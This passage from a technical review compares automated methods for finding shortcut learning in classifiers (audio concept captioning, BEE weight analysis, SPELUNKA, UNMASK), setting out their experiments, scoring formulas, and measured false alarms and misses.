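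For the chest X-rays, they used 400 images and about 10,000 words. They call the "wiring" concept an obvious shortcut but did not test it by adding or removing wires. A radiologist might reasonably call an X-ray with a pacemaker abnormal, so even if a test confirmed the effect, an expert would need to judge whether it was a shortcut.

The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate for real images. The researchers set a stricter significance threshold to allow for the thousands of words, but their test treats repeated analyses of the same images as independent, so with enough repeats, even a tiny effect becomes significant. The lists also contain words that make little sense. When a larger model had to tell fish from golf balls, its top 25 words for fish included "carp" and "fishing" but also "syndicate" and "syrian". The researchers describe the method as a source of hypotheses for people to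 check.

### Captions for the sounds behind a decision

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) adapted the procedure to sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They paired each of five target sounds with a companion sound that often occurs beside it, such as laughter with applause. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips where the target always came with its companion and another on clips without the companion.

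To find which sounds a classifier relies on, the method divides each clip into segments of a tenth of a second, masks different segments and measures how the output changes. It keeps the most important 10% of the clip and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe what remains of 30 clips per class. A language model merges each audio-language model's descriptions into five concepts, and the final list includes only concepts that at least three of the six models produced.

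The table covers the classifiers trained with the companion sound. Each recall figure is the average of the classifier's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips.

| Target and companion | Recall with the companion | Recall without it | Concepts on the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
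| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four of the classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the system clearly named it for three of them. For the fourth, it described the wind only as a "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips to identify it. The dog classifier had not learned to rely on clocks, and no clock appeared on its list.

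Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their score checks only whether the expected concept is on the list, so invented concepts do not lower it. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the list was "beep", "applause", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The researchers explain "explosion" as a misidentified burst of applause, and "beep" as music that the silencing had cut short. Crowd noise was present in 21 of the 30 clips, but they did not test whether the classifier used it. An auditor would have had to investigate three concepts besides applause, at least two of which the audit had introduced.

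Voting also removed a correct answer. Only one of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, recognised the wind, so the concept missed the threshold. On its own, this model named the expected sound for all ten classifiers, but an auditor couldn't have known in advance which model to trust.

### Reading shortcuts from a classifier's weights

Some automatic methods look for words that are common in the captions of misclassified images, so they miss shortcuts that cause no errors in the test data. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEE, which analyzes the classifier's weights instead.

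BEE adds a linear classifier to a model such as CLIP. The weights for each class start as CLIP's representation of the class name. Training moves the weights for "fire truck" away from that starting point and towards whatever else helps to identify the photographs, including firefighters. BEE takes candidate concepts from automatic captions of the training images, and a language model and a dictionary of word relations filter out those that refer to the classes themselves. It then scores concept $c$ for class $k$ by

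$$s_{k,c}=w_k\cdot M(c)-\min_{j}\, w_j\cdot M(c),$$

where $w_k$ is the trained weight vector of the class and $M(c)$ is the representation of the concept. If "firefighter" has a similarity of 0.30 to the fire truck weights and 0.05 to those of the least similar class, it scores 0.25. A concept that is about equally similar to every class scores close to zero.

The formula uses the final weights without subtracting the starting ones, so a high score could come from a link between firefighters and fire trucks that CLIP already had before this training. Păduraru and colleagues believe most of the shortcuts come from the new dataset, but acknowledge they can't formally separate the two sources.

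To test the firefighter cue on an ImageNet classifier, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl and 1,000 of peafowl with firefighters, none with a fire truck. The classifier recognised all the peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second, and it labelled 93.4% of the second set as fire trucks. Nearly all its errors were therefore the class that BEE had predicted. A distracting object could explain the missed peafowl, but not this pattern of errors. Other ImageNet networks varied widely on the second set. A version of ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl, while the best networks recognised 99.6%.

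The effect was much smaller in reports on chest X-rays. BEE linked the phrase "chest examination" to reports without a finding. With the phrase added to every report, the share of abnormal reports that the classifier recognised fell by 2.2%.

The researchers also tested whether BEE works without counterexamples. They removed every training photograph of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, then penalised the classifier for relying on the concepts BEE had found. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they penalised random concepts that had passed the filter. In the same experiment on hair colour in celebrity photographs, the gain was less than one percentage point.

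A person still needs to check BEE's list. For offensive online comments, it included "troll" and "hate", which are relevant to whether a comment is offensive. Păduraru and colleagues say they saw no sign at scale that the filter removed too much or too little, but they don't report its error rates. They also warn that captions leave out details of the images, and that CLIP's representation may lose pixel-level cues.

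### When the describing model has the same blind spot

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, worked out what happens when the captions are wrong. Their system audits image search. It captions a collection of images and checks which objects or descriptions are more common among a model's top results for a word than in the whole collection. Suppose the captioner mentions a cue in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. The difference in frequency that the system sees is on average

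$$\Delta_{\text{seen}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

If a cue appears in 40% of the top results and 10% of the collection, the true difference is 30 percentage points. A captioner with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$ would reduce this to 12 points but preserve its direction. If the captioner never mentions the cue, both rates in the captions are zero, and so is the difference. This is likely for a faint scanner texture or file compression, as it is for cues that people can't see.

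The formula also assumes that the captioner makes the same kinds of mistakes everywhere. Suppose no image contains a firefighter, but the captioner mentions one in 30% of the top results and 10% of the collection because its training data linked firefighters with fire trucks. The system would then measure a 20-point difference where none exists. Parent and colleagues found that 14 of 15 associations from one collection of faces had the same direction in another, but a captioner that makes the same mistake in both would also produce this agreement. Comparing several captioners, as they did in some tests, is a better safeguard, although the audio study shows that most of a group can miss the same cue.

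A description can also be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of an internal feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the available texts, a language model will probably describe the feature as responding to "Tom", and further examples from those texts will seem to confirm it. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions were almost exact and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. An auditor who tests the broad description could find little effect and wrongly dismiss a real shortcut.

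### Counting false alarms and misses

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system for text, makes its candidates easier to check. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes patterns, each with a line of code that tests whether a text contains it. A program looks for patterns linked to labels in one part of the data and keeps those whose links also hold in another part. The remaining candidates then go through the same editing test as the patterns in MNLI.

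Ravuru and Srivastava included a control for false alarms. In film reviews, words such as "great" predict the label because they express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to recognise. The system found strong links for such words, but the editing test could check only 13 of them and confirmed none as shortcuts. The researchers also partly measured what the system missed. In a set of online comments labelled for eight demographic groups, it found patterns for six and missed "male" and "female". The system can't find cues that don't fit a simple rule, such as topic or writing style.

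Long lists of candidates need this kind of checking because some will look convincing by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a search for types of question on which a language model makes unusually many errors. Of 20 promising candidates on one benchmark, none remained significant after a correction for the number of patterns tested. The candidate closest to significance was initially linked to a 36-point difference in error rate, but the difference was only 5 points on held-out questions.

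| System | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tile prototypes | Up to 8.5% of images without the cue lost a tile; no rate for the naming step | Up to 14% of images with the cue lost no tile; the naming step found all three known cues |
| Visual concept ranking | No rate for real images | Wrong direction in 8% of tests with a reversed cue; failed on both position pairs |
| Audio captions | Invented concepts not counted | One of four shortcuts named only vaguely |
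| BEE | Not measured | Not measured |
| SPELUNKA | Not measured | Not measured |
| UNMASK | None of 13 sentiment words confirmed as shortcuts | Two of eight demographic groups |

None of these studies compared its system with people who looked at the same examples, not even the two from autumn 2026, on audio and image search, which both leave the final judgement to a person. Kuhn and colleagues' 50 participants saw only the language models' answers, so we can't tell from their 91.2% whether they would have done better or worse with the tiles themselves.
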